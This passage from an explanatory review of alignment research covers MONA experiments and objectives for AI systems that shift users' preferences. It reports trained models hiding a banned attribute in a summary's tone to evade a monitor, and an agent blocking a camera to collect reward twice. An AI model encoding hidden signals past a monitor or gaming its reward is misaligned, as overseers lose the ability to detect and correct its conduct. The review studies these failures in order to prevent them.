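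In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with concern. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

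Both kinds of training used the same rewards, so the difference came from how they assigned credit. Ordinary training credited the summary for the later decision. This resembles steering a user, except that the summary influenced the model's own next step.

The researchers then had the overseer give each loan summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and reward the result, rather than predict which summaries would be useful. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. A company could make the same mistake by scoring a chatbot's early replies with a simulation of how users will rate the whole conversation.

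Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA does not fix sycophancy within a single reply, and that a system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Liang and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by showing evaluators a reply's simulated consequences, so that a soothing answer about a dangerous headache would score badly. But this makes approval depend on outcomes, which can restore the reward for influence over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of outcomes and improve the evaluation of single replies in other ways.

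The method can also reduce performance. A system trained this way is unlikely to find a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first mistook for a blunder. The team did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems and suggested monitoring them instead.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the drawback in the team's third test, a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent can score twice by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original results, the ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

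That MONA agent had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the overseer with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, as a real developer might have to. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks the low completion rate is likely due to too little training, since the agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because the best agent did so little, the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents it.

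None of these experiments included a user whose mind could change. They support the claim that myopic credit can stop a model from setting up a later reward, but they don't test whether overseers would recognise a reply that changes a user over many conversations.

### Choosing whose preferences count

These methods mostly try to make a system indifferent to whether it changes people. Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should aim for when people's preferences will change anyway. In their dynamic-reward model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, θ, which the system can alter. They say a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would if the system did nothing. This definition includes side effects that training never rewarded.

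Bob shows why the objective matters. Exposing him to conspiracy theories earns −100 before his conversion and 100 afterwards, while leaving him alone earns 10 per step before it and −100 afterwards. Over three steps, we can score the two policies by his view at each moment, by his original view or by his final view:

| Whose view scores every step | Always leave him alone | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
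| Bob at that moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Scoring by his original view seems right here, but it fails in another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

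Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do for Bob, for Derek and for a reader who likes clickbait now but would trust the site less afterwards. All three start in their original state of mind.

| Objective | View used for scoring | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Current view at each step | Exposes him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
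| Final reward | View at the end | Exposes him | Pushes poetry | News |
| Initial reward | View at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Views the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current view, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Current view, one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Clickbait |
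| Privileged reward | One view the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Several of these objectives correspond to methods already in use. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resemble the first, and chatbots trained on ratings resemble final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. The preference-shift penalty and path-specific objectives use initial views or natural shifts.

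Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid questionable influence in all three cases. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This can permit influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every future Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But more often some version of the person objects, so the system does nothing.

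Such caution would rule out help that many people want. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. The rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone and many would want it to nudge Diana, but an objective based only on these rewards cannot produce both behaviors.

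Carroll and colleagues object to concluding from the total reward that converting Bob makes his life better overall, because adding the numbers assumes we can compare the satisfaction of two different Bobs. They also give a case in which maximizing the total goes against what the person prefers at every stage. We can picture a calm person whom the system can excite. When calm, they rate doing nothing at 5 and being excited at 0. When excited, they rate doing nothing at 25 and more excitement at 20. They would therefore prefer the system to do nothing in both moods. Starting from calm, doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while exciting them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the real-time objective favors exciting them.

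Another possible reply is that Bob's original dislike should be stronger than −100, since he would be giving up many years of his old outlook. But the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the model sets no limit on these increases.

These examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real product. The reward values are invented, and the model assumes that the designer knows every state of mind a person could reach. Choosing an objective may be easier for a system with a narrow purpose. The designer of a maths tutor could reasonably score lessons by what students will think once they understand the subject, even if those students would rather skip the exercises today.
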